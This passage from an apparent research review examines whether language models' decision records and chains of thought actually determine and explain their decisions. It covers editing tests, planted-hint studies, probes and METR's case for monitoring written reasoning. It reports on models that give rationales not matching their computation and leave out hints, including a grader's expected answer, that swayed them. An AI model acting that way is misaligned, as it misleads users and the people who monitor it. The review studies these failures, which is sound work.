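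The losses may be partly due to the models, which were all small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Han and colleagues found that the weaker ones struggled to follow the steps, and a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. The models also had to do the arithmetic themselves. Today's models follow long instructions much better, so the losses would probably be smaller now.

Better models would not remove every disadvantage of AHP, because the method does not suit some questions. A microwave falls under the Uniform Commercial Code because it is a good. AHP uses a weighted sum, so a high score on some other criterion can change that answer when it should not. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini both got all 15 questions in this task right without AHP, but got 13 and 14 right, respectively, with AHP in one prompt.

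An organisation may accept some loss of accuracy in return for steps that people can inspect and correct, but it first needs to know how large the loss is.

### Rating the risk of bias in medical trials

Medical researchers have tested language models on a widely used procedure for reviewing the evidence on a treatment. Reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias with a form from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews. The current form, RoB 2, has detailed questions about the trial, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for each of five areas, and then into an overall rating. A language model can answer the questions while the rules produce the ratings, which is the division of labour that Jansen and Pehlke recommend.

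In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the questions for 40 trials and also give its own ratings. Three trained reviewers rated the same trials. In the 20 trials rated on the effect of actually following the treatment, the model's own overall rating agreed with the reviewers' 70% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% when the researchers instead applied the rules to the model's answers.

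This is weaker support for not letting the model draw the conclusion than it appears, because the reviewers had rated all 20 trials as high risk, and answering "high risk" every time would have scored 100%. The ratings of the other 20 trials varied more. Agreement on those was 65% by either method, lower than the 75% that answering "some concerns" every time would have scored. The model took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for a reviewer.

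*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, by writing the rules of RoB 2 into its prompt and comparing its ratings of 29 trials with Cochrane's. "Some concerns" and "high risk" counted as one category. The model agreed with Cochrane on 73.1% of the areas in a first round and 75.9% in a second. Rating every area as low risk would have agreed with Cochrane 78.6% of the time, but would have missed every problem Cochrane found.

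In 55 of its 74 disagreements with Cochrane, the model had extracted the same facts as the human reviewers but reached a different conclusion. Giving a model better documents would therefore not resolve most disagreements of this kind.

People also disagree about these ratings. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from early 2025 with published human ratings. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27 to 0.39 on 100 trials rated with the older form, RoB 1, but only 0.06 to 0.13 on 100 trials rated with RoB 2. Kappa between trained reviewers on RoB 2 is typically just 0.15 to 0.20. When experts agree so little, a model's disagreement with one published rating does not show that the model is wrong. Nyrhi and colleagues suggest using models as second assessors, with people settling the differences.

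Sometimes the wording of the form causes the disagreement. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues studied a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions about how well researchers report a certain type of statistical analysis. Five models disagreed with human experts most on questions that were ambiguous or had conditions attached, and agreement rose after the team reworded them. The human answers still came from the original wording, so the study does not show whether the rewording would also make people agree more with each other. QOC can have the same problem, since a criterion may be a single word, such as "benefit", which a model and a council may understand differently.

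### Structured techniques and human analysts

Long use of a method is not evidence that it improves decisions, though it is part of the appeal of Jansen and Pehlke's proposal. Intelligence agencies, for example, train analysts in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws up a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. The technique is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence that supports a favoured idea.

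*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reviews a randomised trial with 50 analysts. Those trained in the technique were no more accurate than the others, and their probability judgements may have become less coherent. However, 80% of the untrained group drew up a table like the technique's without being told to, so the trial did not really compare structured with unstructured analysis.

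In a new experiment, Dhami and colleagues showed 161 university staff and students the same kind of evidence in the standard table, a table with the hypotheses as rows, or plain text. People who saw the hypotheses as rows were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias. The standard table and the text had no such benefit. In a further study of 62 Dutch military analysts, most did not show the bias in the first place. Structure can evidently help, but the effect may depend on the layout, and the prescribed layout may be the wrong one.

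*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) argues that analysts who work without a structured technique are not necessarily relying on flawed intuition, and that an imperfect technique is not necessarily better than none. The second point also applies to language models, since most of Han and colleagues' versions of AHP were less accurate than using no technique.

### The same verdict for different reasons

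A procedure could match every human verdict but for different reasons. Suppose the members of a DAO approve a proposal because they trust the applicant, while the QOC table favours it for its high technical feasibility scores. The decisions agree, but the table would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the members approved the proposal.

In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch by testing ten models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Cochrane's two forms. For the older form, experts had copied out the sentences that justified their ratings. Depending on the model, between 32% and 48% of all answers had the right rating but evidence that did not closely match the experts' sentences. They call these answers "blind guesses", which is probably too harsh for some of them, because a different sentence in the same article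 may support the same rating. When the models did find the right evidence, they still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases.

On RoB 2, the models' ratings did not always follow from their own answers. In 88% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an area the rating that the rules implied. But errors accumulated across stages, and only 45% of its assessments were consistent from beginning to end.

Han and colleagues found that human-looking reasons do not guarantee correct answers. They had another language model judge which version of AHP produced criteria most like those of the law students. For GPT-4o-mini, the three-prompt version's criteria were judged closest on 40 of 75 questions, and the one-prompt version's on only 13. Yet the one-prompt version answered 78.3% of questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for the three-prompt version.

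Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. An explanation needs evidence that the account reflects what produced the decision. Wang writes about models that explain people's choices, but the distinction also applies to the DAO experiment. A QOC run that matches the vote has predicted it, and its table provides a rationale. A system that guessed the vote first and then wrote a table to fit would do both equally well.

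To tell the two apart, researchers could double a proposal's budget, or change something else that ought to matter, and see whether the members' votes and the scores in the table shift in the same way. Jansen and Pehlke could fairly object that they want the table to explain the AI's decision, not the members'. The reasons would then not have to match, but the matching votes would not be evidence that the table explains anything.

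### The missing comparison

Neither of the two papers by Jansen and Pehlke compares the same model with and without the procedure. GPT-5 rejected 46 proposals that the members had approved. It might have rejected the same 46 if asked for a simple yes or no on each proposal, in which case QOC only added a table to decisions the model would have made anyway. Or the procedure may have caused many of the rejections, for example because agents with different roles each found something to object to. An organisation that adopted QOC would then lose good projects because of the method rather than the model.

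The same uncertainty affects the other two evaluations, because GPT-5 may be able to name the main influences on freight, or predict a peaceful end to a crisis, without any pipeline. The missing experiment for the DAO votes would take only 102 short prompts per model.

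## Does the written record actually determine the decision?

A decision record explains a decision only if the decision depends on it. One way to test this is to change an entry and see whether the decision changes as it should. In the school heating example, system B beat system A by 6.3 to 6.2. If the council raises A's benefit score from 8 to 9, A's total rises by 0.5 to 6.7, so A should now win. If the recommendation is still B, it did not come from the table.

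Some edits should not change the decision. For example, raising one of B's scores only increases its lead. The test is therefore whether the decision matches the one the edited record implies.

With a code-computed decision, ordinary code calculates the result from the record, so the result reflects any edits to the record. With a model-announced decision, the language model fills in the record, reads it back and writes the decision itself. The original question is still in the prompt, so the model can answer it directly without using the record. Both designs can produce the same record and decision, so a reader who sees only those can't tell which design was used.

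### Editing a model's checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested model-announced decisions by editing the records of 12 open models, which had between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the record into exactly one decision, so every edit has one correct outcome:

- *Grading chemistry answers.* The model marks six to eight statements about a student's answer as true or false. The grade is the number of true statements.
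- *Checking claims.* The model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, then declares the claim supported or refuted.
- *Checking statements about a table.* The model writes a formal query that would test the statement, then announces the query's result.
- *Predicting what code returns.* The model writes down the value of each variable as a short Python function runs, then announces the function's output.

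The model first filled in a record and gave a decision. The researchers then inserted an error into the record if it was correct, or replaced it with the correct record if it was wrong. They gave the model the same question with the edited record as the start of its answer, and had it write only the decision.

One chemistry question asks why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom, and why the energy required jumps from 4,356 to 16,091 kilojoules per mole at the fifth electron. For one student's answer, the model Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist statements as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then kept the answer the same but changed one statement from true to false, the statement that the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy. With six statements now marked true, the model gave a 6, so its decision followed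 the edit. The researchers would have counted another 7 as a failure.

For a weaker answer to the same question, the model marked four statements as true but gave a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues describe this checklist as supporting a 6, but by their own rule the grade should have been 4. When they replaced it with the correct checklist, which had two true statements, the model followed the correction and gave a 2.

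### How often the decisions followed

The table shows averages over the 12 models.

| Task | Decision matched the unedited record | Decision matched the edited record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grades | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Claims | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Statements about a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues write that the models appear consistent with their own records until someone edits them. This overstates consistency on the table task, where the announced result matched the model's own query in only 29% of cases. Even when a decision had matched the unedited record, it failed to match the edited one in about a quarter of cases on the table task, 28% on chemistry, 35% on claims and half on code.

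In the code task, a model can reach an answer without using its record. One function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 becomes 4 and then 8. If the 4 in the record is changed to a 7, a model that follows the record should output 14. But the function and the input are still in the prompt, so a capable model can work out 8 from them. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record in 74% of the code cases and the edited one in 17%. On chemistry grades, which are hard to guess without counting the true statements, it matched the unedited record 83% of the time and the edited one just as often.

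The function's correct output is 8, and the prompt had not warned the model about edits, so a model that ignores a false entry may be doing what most users would want. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the corrections, which the models mostly followed less often than the errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could only correct records that the model had got wrong, and those were probably the harder cases. The result still matters, because a teacher or loan officer who edits a record will usually be trying to correct it.

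The 12 models are older and mostly much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and the researchers switched off the mode in which the Qwen models reason at length before answering. Newer models will make fewer counting mistakes, but they can also answer more questions without the record, and the largest model did worst on a task it could answer that way. Even in a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratings in the study of medical trials did not always follow from the model's own answers.

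### Handing the last step to code

In a second experiment, eight of the models filled in the record and then passed it to a tool, an external program that a model can run by writing a command in a set format. The program's result was the decision, and the models no longer announced one themselves. For a chemistry answer, the command contained the list of trues and falses, and the program counted the trues.

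The tool largely solved the problem. Somov and colleagues measure the gap between how often a decision matches the unedited record and how often it matches both versions. With the tool, this gap fell below three percentage points for most combinations of model and task. Two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on chemistry, partly because they had trouble writing the command. A QOC system whose code reads the stored scores directly avoids this source of error because the model doesn't have to copy anything.

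The researchers conclude that much of the original gap arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule. For the code task, they conclude instead that capable models had been bypassing the record. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from announcing a different result. On the claims task, the gap may also have arisen because the instructions did not spell out how the answers combine into a verdict, so the models had to infer the rule from examples.

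A decision that follows from the record can still be wrong. With the tool, the average share of correct answers fell from 49% to 28% on the table task and from 40% to 30% on code. This is probably because a model that had written a faulty query could sometimes still get the answer right by looking at the table, whereas the tool ran the query as written. Such a shortcut makes the record misleading, but it can also correct an error. An organisation that leaves the last step to code loses this chance of correction, so errors in the record will lead to more wrong decisions.

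Filling in a record can lower accuracy even without the tool, as it did with most versions of AHP. Eleven of the models also judged the claims without a checklist and were right 82% of the time on average. When they filled in a checklist before giving a verdict, they were right 61% of the time.

### Stronger instructions and extra training

Somov and colleagues also tried telling the models that someone might have edited the record and that it took priority over the original question. The strongest version told them to treat the record as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. The researchers conclude that such instructions achieve little, but their full results vary more than that suggests. These are the shares of cases in which the decision matched both the unedited and the edited record:

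| Model | Chemistry, standard prompt | Chemistry, strongest prompt | Claims, standard prompt | Claims, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27% | 17% | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 52% | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 75% | 70% | 50% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 64% | 66% | 59% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% | 86% | 10% | 1% |

On the other two tasks, most models hardly changed. An instruction may help a particular model on a particular task, but an organisation would have to test that combination before relying on it.

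The researchers also trained the two models with 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to give the better one. The better response followed the edited record, while the worse one kept the original decision. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of cases that matched both records rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry and from 30% to 37% on code. On claims it fell from 31% to 29%, although the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. Llama-3.1 8B gained 12 points on code, with large differences between training runs, but no more than three points on any other task. Training helped these two models more than instructions did, but much less reliably than having code perform the last step.

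### Which procedures leave the decision to the model?

The analytical procedures described earlier differ in how far the code goes.

| Procedure | What code works out | What takes the last step |
|---|---|---|
| QOC with a separate calculation | Totals and the winning option | Code |
| Risk scoring | Scores and ranking | Code |
| Weighing arguments for and against a claim | Strength of the claim | Code |
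| Games | Equilibria and Pareto-optimal outcomes | The model, which writes the recommendation |
| Vester's Sensitivity Model | Sums, roles and feedback loops | The model, which recommends an intervention |
| QOC inside a chain of thought | Nothing | The model |
| AHP carried out by prompts | Nothing | The model |

Jansen and Pehlke call the logic of their processes "fully deterministic". This is accurate for the last step of QOC, because the option with the highest total wins even if the model would have picked a different one. Jansen and Verdot propose that a DAO should eventually accept the agents' result without a human vote, and that result would at least follow from the recorded scores.

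The games and Vester's method end with advice from the model, and that step is not deterministic. Suppose a company corrects an influence rating, and the code reclassifies a factor from active to reactive. The table of roles changes, but the model might keep recommending that factor because companies in that position usually start there. Pehlke and Jansen's instruction to stick to the calculated results may prevent this, but their evaluations don't include editing a record to see whether the advice changes accordingly. Until someone tests this, it is safer to treat the code's output as the finding and the model's text as commentary on it.

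The AHP versions by Han and colleagues leave even more to the model. Han and colleagues say the last of their fixed agents calculates a weighted score for each option, but its prompt includes no request for these scores, so the model might name the same option even if the weights were reversed. They compared the models' answers and criteria with people's, which can't show whether the weights had any influence. Swapping the largest and smallest weights and running the last prompt again would be an easy way to find out.

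### Splitting questions and running solvers

By 2023, researchers had found that models often gave the same answer after someone altered their chain of thought. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to make answers depend more on the written steps by splitting questions into smaller ones. For instance, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, a model separately answers when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004).

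Researchers compared an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into smaller ones. In one, the model wrote all the smaller questions and answers in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each smaller question in a separate prompt that did not contain the original question. To test whether the written steps determined the final answer, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and asked for the final answer again.

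| Method | Answer changed after a mistake | Correct answers without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 9.6% | 86.0% |
| Smaller questions in one text | 28.7% | 85.6% |
| Smaller questions in separate prompts | 33.6% | 81.8% |

Answers depended more on the steps when the model had split the question into parts, but using separate prompts reduced accuracy somewhat. A mistake in one step does not necessarily affect the conclusion, so nobody knows how many answers should have changed. Somov and colleagues later removed this uncertainty by using fixed rules.

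Separate prompts also reduced the effect of misleading hints. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a chain of thought but by 9.2 with separate prompts. This is some support for giving a model small, well-defined tasks, as Jansen and Pehlke do. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues still had the model combine the smaller answers, and they note that it could ignore any that didn't support its final answer.

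Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took that last step away from the model. Their model translates a question into a program with plain-language comments, and a solver, which is software that applies fixed rules of logic or arithmetic, runs the program to get the answer. For a word problem about three parked cars and two more arriving, the model writes code that adds 3 and 2, and a Python interpreter returns 5. The method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten sets of questions. The questions were in areas such as arithmetic, planning and family relationships, where a good program can capture everything that matters, but a funding proposal is much harder to translate into a program.

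### Executable reasoning graphs

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, including Somov, October 2026) describes a version of this idea in which the model writes a graph. The team trained four small models to break a problem into nodes. Some nodes hold numbers from the problem, and others hold operations that take earlier nodes as inputs. Code then runs the graph, and the value of the last node is the answer. The training rewarded valid graphs, correct results and overlap with a reference graph.

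This method had the highest average accuracy of the seven compared on four of five problem sets. On competition mathematics, it got only 19% right, compared with 61% for models trained to reason in ordinary text. The researchers suspect the free-text models benefited from earlier exposure to many of those problems. They also accept that graphs may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning, which many decisions people might want to make with QOC would require.

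To test whether the models used their graphs, the researchers had them give an answer after writing the graph, then repeated the editing test. Training also rewarded answers that matched the graph. The answers matched both the original and the edited graph in only 40% of cases on competition mathematics, 48% on computer-generated arithmetic and 52% on logic problems. Models that had only seen two examples in the prompt managed 2%, 2% and 29%, so the training helped a great deal.

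The figure was zero on a fourth set of problems, school word problems in which the researchers had redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division so that the familiar answers were wrong. When code ran Qwen3-4B's graphs under the new definitions, 44.3% of the results were correct. Of the answers the model itself gave, 0.2% were correct under the new definitions and 42% were correct for the original problems.

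Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model was reciting memorised answers. It may instead have read its own graph and applied ordinary arithmetic by default, which would give the same numbers. In either case, the graph would have misled a user who took it as an explanation of the model's stated answer, although it correctly explained the answer that the code produced.

### Where the scores come from

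Code determines exactly how the record leads to the decision, but it does not check whether the record is correct. Lyu and colleagues say they do not claim that the model's translation of a question is interpretable. In one of their examples, the model is asked whether a pear would sink in water. It supplies the densities of both, and the solver compares them. If the model had given the pear a density higher than water's, the solver would have concluded that the pear sinks, and the program would still have faithfully described how the solver reached that answer.

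The same condition applies to other work on solvers. *Logic-LM* (2023) guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly, and *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) still has to allow for errors models make when translating a problem into logic.

A benefit score of 6 for heating system B can't be checked in a reference work the way the density of a pear can. Jansen and Pehlke acknowledge that data invented by one agent can pass through the later steps and distort the result. The model could also select B first and then produce scores that make B win. The code would add up those scores correctly, and the table would pass every editing test the council tried.

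## Do the model's stated reasons reflect what it computed?

In the school heating example, the model might justify A's benefit score of 8 by writing that the system would lower heating bills. This reason is faithful only if the expected savings helped produce the 8. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, mostly on a model's chain of thought rather than on short reasons like this one.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

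Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model gave an explanation of how it added 36 and 59 that did not match its computation. Researchers traced the computation and found that one part of the network estimated the rough size of the result while another worked out the last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

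Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. Something similar could happen when a model gives a score. Training data contain many sentences in which people justify a rating, and a model can write such a sentence however it arrived at its score.

In other calculations, the researchers found evidence of the model's stated steps in some cases but not others. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, they found that the network represented the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it gave the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation it described. When a user hinted at the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that led to it.

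This kind of tracing is too slow for a whole decision record, because a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. It also captures only part of the computation.

### Planting a hint

A faster test is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the answer changes but the chain of thought never mentions the addition, the stated reasoning omits a cause of the answer. Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. According to the forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar questions with and without such a feature and found that it influenced the answers but did not appear in the reasoning.

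Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results: Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
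3. If it switches to that answer, the case counts as influenced.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint as a reason for the answer.

With 498 questions, this took 41,832 runs and produced 10,276 influenced cases for the five hints that consisted of text.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced cases | Hint acknowledged |
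|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often. The professor's opinion is probably the hint most similar to what a model would see in a real decision, such as a council's prompt that mentions the mayor prefers system B. In nearly half of the cases with the professor's opinion, the reasoning did not present that opinion as a reason.

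The test covers only influences that researchers thought to plant. An explanation that mentions the professor may still omit other influences, and some of the answers may have switched by chance.

The measured rates also depend on who or what judges the text. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) isolates the effect of the standard by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 texts. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of them, the same search followed by a panel of three language models found it in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%.

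For the professor's opinion, the panel's figure was 97.3% and Claude's was 53.9%. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, and the panel did not review its matches. Claude was supposed to check whether the answer depended on the opinion, and a text can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness by one method and seventh by another. A single percentage therefore describes a model poorly, though even the method that found the most acknowledgements found none in 17% of cases.

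A decision record would usually contain a short reason beside each score rather than the full chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chain of thought and the final answer for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers contained these words.

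A keyword search is crude, and a short answer has less room to mention an improper influence. But this also means that someone who reads only the short answer is less likely to learn of one. An organisation that stores the reason beside each score but deletes the chain of thought would lose the text most likely to reveal such an influence.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought and see if the answer changes, much as others edited checklists to test whether the decision changed too. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. According to Young's summary, their main finding was that the answer's dependence on the written reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

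A model can follow its stated reasoning even when it could have reached the same answer without it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which tested five small models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. To test whether a model needed its reasoning, they took questions it had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, no more than 20% of the answers changed. To test whether a model would follow the reasoning, they inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, more than half of the answers changed for every model.

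On that task, the models mostly did not need their reasoning to reach the answer, yet they often followed false reasoning when given it. This limits what the editing tests on decision records can prove. If a model changes its decision after someone edits its table, it can follow the table, but it may have reached its original decision without it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where further reasoning stops mattering. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They used only cases where the reasoning had clearly helped.

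Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In maths problems solved by gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that causes it the commitment boundary. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often hedged and rechecked after that, but the answer hardly ever changed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also found a point after which more text contributes little, but later, around 70% to 85% of the way through on most tasks.

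As a further test, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, alterations after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so the researchers go too far when they write that this text has little or no influence. Their comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the earlier and later text. When they altered the earlier part, they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to notice and correct the errors. Still, if a model's output says it will double-check a score, that is weak evidence that any checking took place.

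### Reading the answer before the reasoning

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers. To find out whether a model has settled on an answer early, researchers record the activations just before the first word of reasoning, let the model finish, and train a probe to predict the final answer from those activations. They then test the probe on new questions.

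Cox and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probes scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and on whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports questions. The answer was less predictable in advance on logical deduction, where the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88 and the model had more to work out. Reasoning helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, compared with a rise from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

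A successful probe might only detect features of the question that make one answer likely, rather than a decision the model had made. Cox and colleagues therefore used a technique called steering, pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The models then sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, and one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, neither kind of push had much effect on a model trained to reason at length.

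Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did find such an effect in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. Probes predicted this decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and question set. The strongest steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of steering.

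In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play the song. After steering, its reasoning ended with a decision to set the volume to 100. This shows that a model can write an argument for a decision that the argument did not produce. It doesn't show how often models do this for their own decisions, because the researchers imposed this one. The early prediction also matched one made at the end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may change some decisions.

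Difficulty seems to matter in much larger models too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe of the model's internal state could predict at each point in the reasoning with what another language model could infer from the text so far. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on exam questions that mostly require recall and on graduate-level science questions. It then measured the average gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the other model's did. A value near zero means that the text and the internal state progress together.

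| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, while the text read as if the model were still working it out. On the science questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning progressed at about the same pace as its internal state. Boppana and colleagues also found that models backtracked or reported sudden insights almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the predicted answer, so at least some of these passages reflect real changes in the model's internal state. Scalena and colleagues agree that harder problems may involve more real deliberation, but found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty.

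Scoring a heating system from 0 to 10 is probably more like a recall task than a graduate-level science problem. The model can produce a plausible number without first writing out any reasoning.

### The case for relying on written reasoning

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that researchers have expected too much of the chain of thought. METR wants to know whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if the account is incomplete. It compares the text to a scratchpad. If a task is too complex for a single pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate steps, which a reader can then see.

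Earlier studies used hints so simple that a model could use them without writing about them, so METR built 131 clues of varying difficulty. One hard clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The model had failed each mathematics problem in all ten attempts, and it had to write the answer itself instead of picking from a list, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

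METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. In only three did a model plausibly fail both to show the steps and to mention the clue, and METR suspects even those may be labelling errors. This standard is more lenient than the one in the hint studies. For example, suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The response counts as faithful under this standard because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is made up. Under a stricter standard that required the model to mention the clue, the results were not reliable even for complex clues.

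METR also had OpenAI's o3 model judge, without seeing the clue, whether a response had used one. It correctly classified 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well on clues that required no written reasoning. However, the models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them use the clues. This prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

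*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. It responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers it sampled, 16 of 42 did so. People often give incomplete reasons, and these can be useful, but how much an omission matters depends on what is missing. A loan applicant who is told about two defaults but not about the postcode has been misled if the postcode changed the decision.

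METR's argument is convincing for tasks that force the model to write down its work, but a decision table may contain few of them. A model can read that a heating system is cheap to run and write 8 straight away. Scoring is then more like the tests with simple hints, where models often left out what had influenced them. o3's success at detecting clues may not carry over either, because it had to tell a solved maths problem from a copied answer, whereas a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of an 8 can have identical wording.

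Procedures could apply METR's finding by including tasks that need intermediate steps. For example, the model could write out how much an applicant has left after rent and instalments before it rates affordability. The reader could then at least check those steps against the application.

Such checks are needed even when the model's answers are correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each reasoning step depended on earlier text that did not logically support it. Across mathematical and multi-step questions, this hidden dependence tended to be higher when there was more uncertainty about the answer, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

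### Putting the internal computation into words

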